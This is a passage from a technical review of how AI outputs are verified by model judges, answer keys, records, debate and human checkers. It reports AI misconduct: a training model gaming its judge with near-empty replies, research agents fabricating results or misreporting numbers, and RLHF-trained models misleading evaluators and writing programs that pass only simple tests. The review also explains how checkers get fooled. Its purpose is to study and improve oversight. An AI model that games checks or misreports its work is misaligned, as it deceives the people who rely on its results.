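| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.3% | 25.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11.9% | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 7.4% | 1.3% |

With the original key, most judges rarely accepted a wrong answer. With the replaced key, GPT-4o mainly rejected answers it should have accepted, while Qwen-2.5-72B more often accepted answers that contradicted the key. GPT-5 usually followed the key. Larger models within a family were not consistently better at following it.

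Lee and colleagues found strong evidence that the judges' own beliefs caused the drop in accuracy. When the replacement answer matched what the judge already believed, the drop nearly disappeared. It was larger for random replacements than for plausible ones, for famous names than for obscure ones, and for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced the drop on NQ-Open from 37 to 23 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the drop with random replacements but reduced it with plausible ones.

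These results seem to conflict with the physics study, in which judges followed false keys. But the physics judges were newer, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer models follow keys more closely. The keys also differed. A model has probably learned who Mowgli's enemy is, but it hasn't learned the answer to an unfamiliar calculation, so a key with a result ten times too large doesn't contradict anything it has learned.

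The two studies also count errors differently. Lee and colleagues treat overriding a false key as a failure, because the instructions made the key authoritative, whereas Yeadon and colleagues treat following one as a failure, because the human marks were the ground truth. To do well on both measures, a judge would have to distinguish when it should follow the key. A developer with a reliable key is better off with a judge that follows it, but such a judge reproduces every error in an unreliable key.

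### Accepting nearly empty answers

A judge can also fail to compare an answer with the correct key even when it has no belief that conflicts with the key. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the right answers and was rewarding responses that matched them. The model in training stopped solving problems and began to reply with little more than phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

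The researchers then tried ten such replies, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. With the correct key in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Some individual rates were much higher than these averages, and on one set of competition mathematics problems Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

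Ordinary tests of a judge would not reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict 94.3% of the time on a public benchmark of answers with keys, but that figure measures its accuracy on the answers producers normally write. Training pushes producers toward whatever answers the judge will reward, as with the flawed arithmetic checker described earlier.

Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts had mixed results. It lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly empty replies from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty replies and still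 agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

### Showing the judge less

Removing the question from the prompt was also very effective. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the reply and the key, its average acceptance rate for nearly empty replies fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set. One plausible reason is that a judge with the question can solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the key, and overlook what the reply contains. Without the question, it can only compare the two texts. But the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a dataset of open-ended reasoning questions, and Zhao and colleagues note that a judge often needs the question to interpret such answers.

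*Verification Mirage* reports a smaller benefit of the same kind, without a key. It introduces a procedure for rechecking answers the model has already accepted. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, then uses the two answers to write a neutral question about the image, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. In a fresh context, it looks at the image and answers only that question. The last step matches this observation to one of the two answers and keeps the original answer only if it is the match.

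The observation step is designed to hide both answers from the model. When the researchers revealed them before the model examined the image, false acceptance on a subset of the questions rose by 3.04 percentage points, from 52.79% to 55.83% (95% interval for the increase, 0.61 to 5.55). This is probably because a model looking for a particular finding is more likely to report it. When the researchers revealed only at the last step which answer was the original, the effect was smaller and could have been chance.

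The whole procedure lowered false acceptance across the five datasets from over 70% to about 40%, but the published averages imply that false rejection rose from about 16% to 38%. On one dataset, rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random made the verifier worse overall, so the gain did not come from strictness alone.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that extra information helps only if it bears on the disputed point. Five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They judged correctly in 48% of cases without help, 44% when given the region's true position along the irrelevant axis, and 57% when given its true position along the relevant axis. The relevant position was enough to identify the right statement, but the models often failed to draw that conclusion.

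### When the answer can be compared with the key

The physics study also included 55 student and AI scripts of five short essays each. Instead of an answer key, these had a list of course content and ideas that a good essay might include. Giving the judges this list did not help them tell better scripts from worse ones. The correlation between their combined ranking and the human ranking was 0.09 without the list and −0.04 with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The human markers barely agreed with one another (average correlation 0.05), so the study had no dependable standard for the judges to match.

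When Yeadon and colleagues added example essays with their marks, the average error fell from about 13 marks out of 100 to about 3, but the correlation stayed near zero. The judges had learned what marks essays usually receive, but not which essays deserved higher ones. On the structured questions, however, the official solution made both the marks and the ranking more accurate.

A key therefore lowers false acceptance when it is correct, the judge bases its verdict on it, and the answer is in a form the judge can compare with the key. Numbers and names usually meet the last condition, but programs usually don't. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so a judge comparing a new program with a reference solution has to work out whether they behave alike. Hidden tests avoid this problem by comparing what the programs do, although they cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

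## Reports and citations that agree with their own records

An answer key helps a judge because the producer had no part in writing it. Many outputs come with supporting documents, such as a results file, a run log or a list of references, that the producer may also have written. A consistency check compares these documents, for example by confirming that every number in a report matches the results file and the log. A false number passes this check if it appears in every document. An independent check gets the answer another way, by running the analysis again or consulting a record that the producer did not write.

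Consistency checks are still worth running, because many false reports contradict their records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in work by AI research agents, cites a study that found 114 breaches of research integrity. In most of them, the agents claimed work they never did or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

Records also help a verifier who would otherwise see only the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a model auditor looked for four kinds of methodological fault in AI-run research projects. It did about as well as chance with only the paper, and significantly better with the logs and code. The logs helped because they contained intermediate steps and outputs that the paper left out. They would have helped less if someone had altered them to match the paper.

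### Tracing, reading and re-running

In the study where the tracing program missed all 25 consistent falsehoods, Dong also tried two other checks on the same reports. Dong started with 74 correct programs for SciCode, a benchmark of research problems with numerical tests written by scientists. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a script to run it, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report that gave a source for every number.

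Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the documents disagreed because of a value a thousand times too large, a wrong sign, a value from another test case, a 5% error or two swapped digits. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same error, either thousandfold or 5%, into the log, the results file and the report, but left the program correct.

The tracing program accepted 25 of the 74 faulty packages, a false-acceptance rate of 34%. That rate depends entirely on how many consistent falsehoods Dong chose to plant. It would be 100% if the producer always kept its documents in agreement.

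The second check was a model auditor that read each package four times, and Dong counted a package as rejected if any reading found a serious fault. The auditor rejected 23 of the 25 consistent falsehoods, 21 for a sound reason and two because of its own wrong calculations. Its false-acceptance rate was therefore 8% if every rejection counts and 16% if only the sound ones do. It usually worked out the result from the program and the inputs. For example, one report gave 1,000 for a measure of the difference between two small probability distributions, and the auditor calculated 1. It also rejected all 49 inconsistent packages, but its prompt included the tracing program's findings.

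The auditor succeeded because the package still contained the correct program and inputs, which it used to do a small independent check by hand. Dong cautions that the packages were short and that the study does not show whether a model could do the same with larger ones. The auditor also rejected 12 of the 74 clean packages, while the tracing program rejected none. Eight of the auditor's 12 objections pointed to real mistakes in how Dong had built the packages.

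For the third check, Dong reran the programs and compared their outputs with the reports. This caught all but four of the 74 faults. In those four, the output was close to zero, and the comparison used a standard tolerance that treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.00000001. If the true output is a trillionth, a reported value a thousand times too large still passes. Two of the four outputs were zero except for rounding error, so those faults hardly mattered.

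Re-running worked well partly because every program was correct, whereas a faulty program gives the same wrong number each time. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes a system for checking agent-written papers against their code, gives the example of a paper that claims to use a particular dataset while its code generates synthetic data. Running that code could reproduce every number in the paper, and only someone who compared the code with the claim would notice the problem.

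A report can also draw wrong conclusions from correct numbers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran the first drafts of papers by research agents and reproduced the reported numbers every time, but four drafts needed major revision and one needed minor revision, mainly because of how the agents had interpreted their results. One agent had set a rule for deciding whether an effect was real. Its control runs, which used scrambled data or different random seeds, produced changes as large as the supposed effect, but the agent presented the effect in its abstract without applying the rule.

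Verifiers often lack what they need to repeat a run exactly. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of the systems it covered released their code, but only 38% released random seeds and execution traces. It concludes that independent re-execution is impossible without seeds and traces. That seems too strong, since a run with new seeds can still show whether a result roughly holds.

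### Data tables that match their description

Dong ran a similar comparison on 280 data tables. Each table had 120 rows of physical measurements and a card giving each column's meaning and unit, and sometimes its permitted range. Half the tables were clean, and the rest each had one of seven planted faults, with 20 tables per fault. Before building any table, Dong wrote a validator, a program that checks the data against the card. A model auditor read the same tables and cards.

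| Check | Faulty tables rejected, of 140 | Clean tables rejected, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Model auditor | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

Together, the validator and the model had a false-acceptance rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 3%. The validator was better at detecting every kind of fault it was designed to find, such as negative values in a column that can't have them. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program can find easily. It was more useful when finding a fault required some understanding of the columns. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres, which is impossible. Dong had converted the average to another unit without changing the label. Mixed units and swapped columns accounted for 18 of the 20 faulty tables that only the model rejected.

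Dong shuffled the values of the target, the quantity the other columns are meant to predict, among 30% of the rows in 20 tables, and neither check caught any of them. Shuffling leaves every value in range and in the right unit, so the table still matches its card. To detect the shuffling, a verifier would need the original measurements or a statistical test of whether the other columns still predict the target.

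A second model, a small Claude, was of little use as an auditor. It rejected 67 of the 140 clean tables, and at least 48 of those rejections relied on a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong row count.

### An amendment record with missing entries

A record from a source other than the producer can also make a verifier worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked model judges whether answers cited documents that were still in force. The documents were RFCs, the numbered technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The publisher of the RFCs keeps an index showing which ones have been replaced, and by which.

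For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one wrong answer, which cited the old document for a date after its replacement, and three correct answers as controls. The first control cited the new document, and the second cited the old document for a date when it was still in force. The third cited a different old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

Without these controls, a judge could score well by rejecting every answer that cites an old document. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 correct answers that cited the old document for an earlier date. The researchers also counted a wrong answer as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced.

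The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so they had to infer it. In some conditions they also saw the cited document's status from an amendment record. When the record was complete, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the wrong answers, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force".

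The table shows how many of these 24 wrong answers each judge caught. The numbers in brackets are false rejections among the 48 correct answers that cited an updated document.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
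| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

The incomplete record raised Gemini's false-acceptance rate on these answers from 4% to 96%. Gemini raised no objection to any of the 23 wrong answers it accepted. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, every judge again caught fewer wrong answers than it had from the texts, although the two halves shared 12 replacements.

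The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it returned no judge to its text-only level. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back most of the false rejections that the record had prevented.

Shah and colleagues take the returning false rejections as a sign that the judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. They argue that a judge that weighed them would have no reason to reject more of the updated documents. But a judge can't tell a correct "in force" from one that a gap has produced, so a warning about gaps should make it trust both less. Careful weighing would therefore also produce some extra false rejections.

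The warning also made the incomplete record at least as useful as no record for three judges. Of the 48 wrong answers, Gemini caught 43 from the texts alone, 25 with the record but no warning, and 46 with both the record and the warning. The corresponding figures were 46, 33 and 47 for GPT-5.5, and 37, 33 and 41 for Claude. None of the three rejected more of the updated documents with the warning than from the texts alone.

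The judges left some conflicts between the record and the texts unreported because the reply format had no option for reporting them. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers. None of the other judges used it more than three times.

The texts were unusually helpful here because a new RFC often repeats much of the old one. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements with nearly identical titles, but only 2 of the 15 with different ones. In a collection of contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes, judges might catch far fewer amendments from the texts alone, so following a record might cause them to miss fewer that they would otherwise have caught. The study covers only four judges and 36 distinct deleted entries, so its ranking of the judges is uncertain.

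### References that a database does not list

A gap in a record tends to cause the opposite mistake with references, because a verifier that can't find a real paper may decide that someone invented it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this on 513 correct references and 606 false ones, mostly in machine learning. Some of the false references describe papers that don't exist, and others give the wrong authors, title or venue for a real paper.

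The table gives the error rates of several verifiers. For the models working alone or with a search tool, the rates exclude references on which the model gave no verdict.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookups | 52.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookups | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, able to search several databases | 3.3% | 47.8% |
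| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Access to databases made GPT-5.1 miss fewer false references but reject slightly more real ones. The increase in rejected real references was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In runs from the same period, access to bibtex-updater cut the share of false references that Claude accepted from 22% to 1% but raised the share of real ones it rejected from 13% to 43%.

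According to Kim and colleagues, these false rejections occurred because the models tended to reject a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. To test this rule, the researchers wrote a simple program that searched three databases for each title. It rejected 72.9% of the real references when a title missing from any one database was enough for rejection, but only 4.9% when the title had to be missing from all three.

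The stricter requirement also let through 74.9% of the false references, largely because a real title with the wrong authors still produces a match. A verifier has to compare the other details with the entry it finds to catch such references, as bibtex-updater does. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results, and those of the two-stage system built on it, as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

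A model that can't look up references checks them against what it learned in training, which is another incomplete record. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of the real references in the main set, where nearly all the papers were from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of the real references to papers from 2024 and 2025.

Lookups worked much better on papers that the databases covered well. The researchers also used 341 journal-article references that ChatGPT had written and people had checked by hand. On these, access to bibtex-updater cut GPT-5.1's false-acceptance rate from 15.4% to 2.5% and its false-rejection rate from 28.5% to 4.5%. Bibtex-updater alone caught all 139 invented articles, but only 3 of the 12 real articles cited with the wrong authors.

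Unlike the RFC judges, who gave too much weight to what a record left out, GPT-5.1 gave too little weight to explicit contradictions. On the main set, bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of the references that listed another paper's authors. GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% of them, even with bibtex-updater's findings in its prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model dismissed the mismatches as database errors.

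Real submissions contain far fewer false references than this benchmark. If 2% of references are false, about 4% of those GPT-5.1 rejects would be false, with or without database searches. For bibtex-updater, the figure would be about 25%. Most rejections would therefore be wrong, and Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review each one.

The figures also depend on what counts as a false reference. About a quarter of the benchmark's false references cite a real work with wrong details, and most such errors are not hallucinations under the 2026 guidelines of ICML, a machine-learning conference. When the researchers treated rejections of these references as mistakes, bibtex-updater alone overtook the two-stage system.

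### How much a record should change a verdict

The matching documents in Dong's 25 consistent falsehoods were no evidence either way. A missing entry in an independent record is evidence, but its strength depends on how complete the record is. The incomplete RFC record listed replacements for only half of the replaced documents and for none of the current ones, so a missing entry should have halved the odds that a document had been replaced. If the texts alone made replacement 90% likely, a missing entry would lower that probability only to 82%. If the record had listed 99% of replacements, a missing entry would lower it to 8%. The judges did not know how complete the record was, and most of their verdicts would have made sense only if it were nearly complete.

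The same reasoning applies to references. Suppose that 2% of references are invented and appear in no database, and that real ones are missing from databases as often as they were in Kim and colleagues' test. A reference missing from at least one of the three databases then has a 2.7% chance of being invented, so its absence is very weak evidence of invention. If it is missing from all three, the chance rises to 29%, which is enough to justify checking the reference further but not rejecting it.

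A record can expose a consistent falsehood if the producer did not shape the record and it has an entry on the disputed point, such as who actually wrote a cited paper. If it has no such entry, the verifier needs to know how many entries are missing. A line that reads only "in force" omits that number, and the judges who saw that line accepted answers they had correctly rejected based on the texts.

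## People who check without seeing the source

People who review an AI model's work often can't consult everything the model has read. Researchers usually study this situation by hiding a text from the reviewer. An adviser, either a model or a person, reads a story, and a judge who hasn't read it must choose between two answers to a question about it. The story is the private information, and the researchers can withhold it from the judge, let advisers quote from it, or give the judge the full text.

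Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates come from models that are long out of date. The differences between conditions may be more likely to still hold, though they also depend on how well a model argues.

### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. In some sessions, one adviser defended an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. In others, two advisers defended opposite answers and could attack each other's claims. The advisers were either GPT-4 or people, mostly from a university debate team.

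*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an automatic filter kept the most persuasive one. Twenty-one judges from an annotation platform gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

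| Help for the judge | Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | Not measured | 60% |
| One adviser with an assigned answer | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Two opposing advisers | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Full text | About 92.5% (estimate) | About 92.5% (estimate) | At least 89% (from another study) |

The last row is the least certain because neither team had judges read the stories. Khan and colleagues took their 89% from the creators of the question set, whose readers picked from four answers instead of two. The 92.5% is an estimate based on how often the advisers, who had read the story, thought the official answer was correct. Hearing from two advisers is therefore probably less reliable than reading the full story, although 88% is very close to 89%. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions,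 so the gap between it and the other figures is also approximate.

Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that a human adviser defended alone, but only 13% of those that GPT-4 defended alone. They also rejected 26% of the right answers GPT-4 defended. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, and that even when it was honest, it could never fully remove their suspicion that it was lying. The 80% in the table is therefore due more to GPT-4's poor lying than to the method of checking.

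Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive. They became more accurate when two opposing advisers both became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. The results with human judges fit this pattern, since replacing GPT-4 with trained human debaters lowered accuracy with one adviser and raised it with two. The evidence from people is weaker, though, because the 10-point difference between one and two human advisers was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser sessions partway through the study, with a somewhat different group of participants.

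### Quotations from the hidden text

In both studies, advisers could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text word for word. A marked quotation gives the judge a small piece of the private information. Khan and colleagues point out that without marked quotations, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

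The mark proves that the words are in the story, but the adviser still chooses which words to show. Suppose the question is whether a character was glad to leave home. An adviser can truthfully quote "she smiled as the ship rose" and leave out the next line, in which her captor orders her to keep smiling. An opponent who has read the story can quote the omitted line.

This kind of omission explains many of the errors. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who consulted one adviser had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer in 74% of their wrong verdicts. The figure for human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study was 52%. With two advisers, the most common problem was that the adviser defending the right answer chose poor quotations or missed important evidence. This accounted for 67% of errors in Khan and colleagues' study and 46% in Michael and colleagues'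 study.

The amount of text revealed mattered less than who selected it. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with human advisers, judges were more accurate with two opposing advisers than with one, even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% compared with 5.8%). A claim is also more likely to be true if an opponent who has read the story and wants to win does not dispute it.

Khan and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 Turbo judged answers when it saw only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was least accurate with only arguments and most accurate with only quotations, because adding arguments helped the adviser with the wrong answer. Nobody ran this comparison with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

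### Advice compared with the article itself

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, with weaker models standing in for human judges. In three of the sets, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with two opposing advisers than with one adviser or none. But every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the article.

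In the other text-only sets, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same material as the advisers. There, listening to two advisers gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the strongest judge did worse. This suggests that much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments came from the text the advisers passed on, and less from argument alone.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the adviser defended the answer it believed, which is closer to ordinary use. On the questions with a hidden article, the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges who heard only this adviser were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When an opponent challenged the adviser, judges rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

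Judges were still more accurate overall with the lone adviser on these questions, where always accepting its choice would score 88%. When an experiment makes the adviser wrong half the time, as the human studies did, judges' accuracy depends more on how well they catch errors. This design probably also makes judges more suspicious than a user who knows that a model is usually right.

Model judges may be poor substitutes for people here. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges outperformed model judges in every condition, scoring 88% against 76% when two advisers argued. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the two kinds of judge respond differently to opposing arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results with model judges may therefore understate what people gain from a second adviser.

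### Three minutes with the passage

A source is of limited use to someone without time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 freelancers a passage, a question, two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. The freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

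In a second task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests, but they did not see the test suite used as ground truth, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues studied how checking changes after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. Because human ratings are expensive, the reward normally comes from an automatic substitute. For the reading task, the researchers tried two substitutes, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

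The table gives the false-acceptance rates before and after training, on tasks where the model was wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

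After training, the reading model made up or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained model's programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

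The evaluators wrote new tests for each finished program, but nearly all were small and simple, like the tests used for the reward. New tests give little protection against errors if they check only what the model has already learned to get right in training.

### Flaws in the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far these results apply to ordinary training. They read Wen and colleagues' code and found that it had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story text. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

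Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the general-preference reward, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in their rerun of the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed near chance. This comparison shows how much the full story mattered for training, but not how much of the gain came from giving it to the reward model, because the model being trained received it too.

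The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on that task or on the other reading reward, or repeat the human trial. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

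The re-examination weakens the claim that standard RLHF would produce outputs like these, but the false-acceptance rates are still valid measurements of how those evaluators judged them. In Wen and colleagues' own control experiment, rewarding the model for being correct made it more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less, which is consistent with the re-examination. Training can also make outputs easier to check. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model learned to write solutions that a weaker verifier could check, and people with limited time also found these solutions easier to check.

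### Explanations in place of passages

A model can also shorten the source for the person checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia, which other people had written to be deceptive, were true. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and some saw the claim with an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

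In the table, false acceptance means agreeing with ChatGPT when it was wrong, and false rejection means disagreeing when it was right. Only participants who received an explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the other rows show how often people reached the same conclusion on their own.

| What the person saw | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
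| Claim only | 59% | 51% | 39% | Not given |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 46% | 21% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 65% | 13% | 1.01 |

The explanation saved people a minute and a half per claim without lowering their overall accuracy. It made them more accurate when ChatGPT was right but less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. At these rates, about 17% of the ChatGPT verdicts that people accepted after reading an explanation were wrong, compared with 22% of all its verdicts. If the people who read the paragraphs had accepted only the verdicts they agreed with, about 14% of the accepted verdicts would have been wrong.

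The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. People who read them did little better than chance on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. The evidence for those claims may have been missing or confusing.

Si and colleagues tried to keep people from following wrong explanations by showing them either an argument for each side or the explanation alongside the paragraphs. Both methods reduced the problem, but neither made people more accurate overall than showing them the paragraphs alone.

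Differences in setup may explain why this result differs from the success of opposing advisers in the hidden-story experiments. ChatGPT wrote its two arguments separately, so neither answered the other, and no software checked the quotations. Some of the arguments were also very poor. One correct claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Arguing against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and presented 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Some participants said they had trusted an explanation because it quoted the retrieved passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

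### Different checkers

The rates in these experiments also depend on who is checking. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with two human advisers, the two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy with two advisers from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Kohli's panel of nine model judges gained much less from voting. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or made up for weak arguments in some of the debates.

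Judges could also set aside the cases they were unsure about. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model increased the number of wrong answers that evaluators accepted with complete confidence.

People had no prior opinion about the hidden stories, which is unusual outside an experiment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs and asked them to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after talking to one. Among those with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence in their wrong answers rose by 20.0% with one adviser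 and 9.9% with two.

The checkers in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were mostly students, freelancers and crowdworkers, with little at stake beyond a bonus or a place on a leaderboard. Wen and colleagues' students could run a program but could not copy it out of the interface, a restriction meant to stop them from asking ChatGPT about it. Comparing conditions within one study shows how information changes people's judgments, but not how often experts would err with time, their usual tools and responsibility for the result. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for human spot checks would need that error rate. An engineer might catch far more errors than these students did in ten minutes if given a day to test a program, or fewer if faced with a long queue and a model that is usually right.

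## Audits of benchmarks that rely on hidden tests

Researchers built most of the verifiers described so far for a single experiment. The hidden tests in this section determine scores that AI companies publish and that customers use to choose models. Some are also used to select programs for training data. Auditors look for mistakes in these tests by rechecking their verdicts with new tests, careful reading, or the judgment of the software's maintainers.

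### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the tests also come from the project. Some fail on the old code and pass on the developers' corrected version, called the reference fix below. Others pass on both versions and show whether a change has broken something else. A change counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the model sees none of the tests.

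Reusing developers' tests makes it easy to build a large benchmark, but the developers wrote those tests to confirm that their own fix worked, not to judge every fix that someone else might write. The tests may therefore miss faults that the developers' fix didn't have, or require details specific to that fix.

In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for unfair tests, according to *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, but the reviewers checked only whether tests would reject valid changes. SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several languages and adds written requirements to each issue.

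### Wrong changes that pass

SWE-bench+ (2024), an early audit, read changes that had passed the tests and found that many had passed only because the tests were weak or the issue text contained the solution. Excluding those changes lowered one agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A solution copied from the issue text may still be correct, so the drop doesn't mean that two thirds of the agent's accepted changes were wrong.

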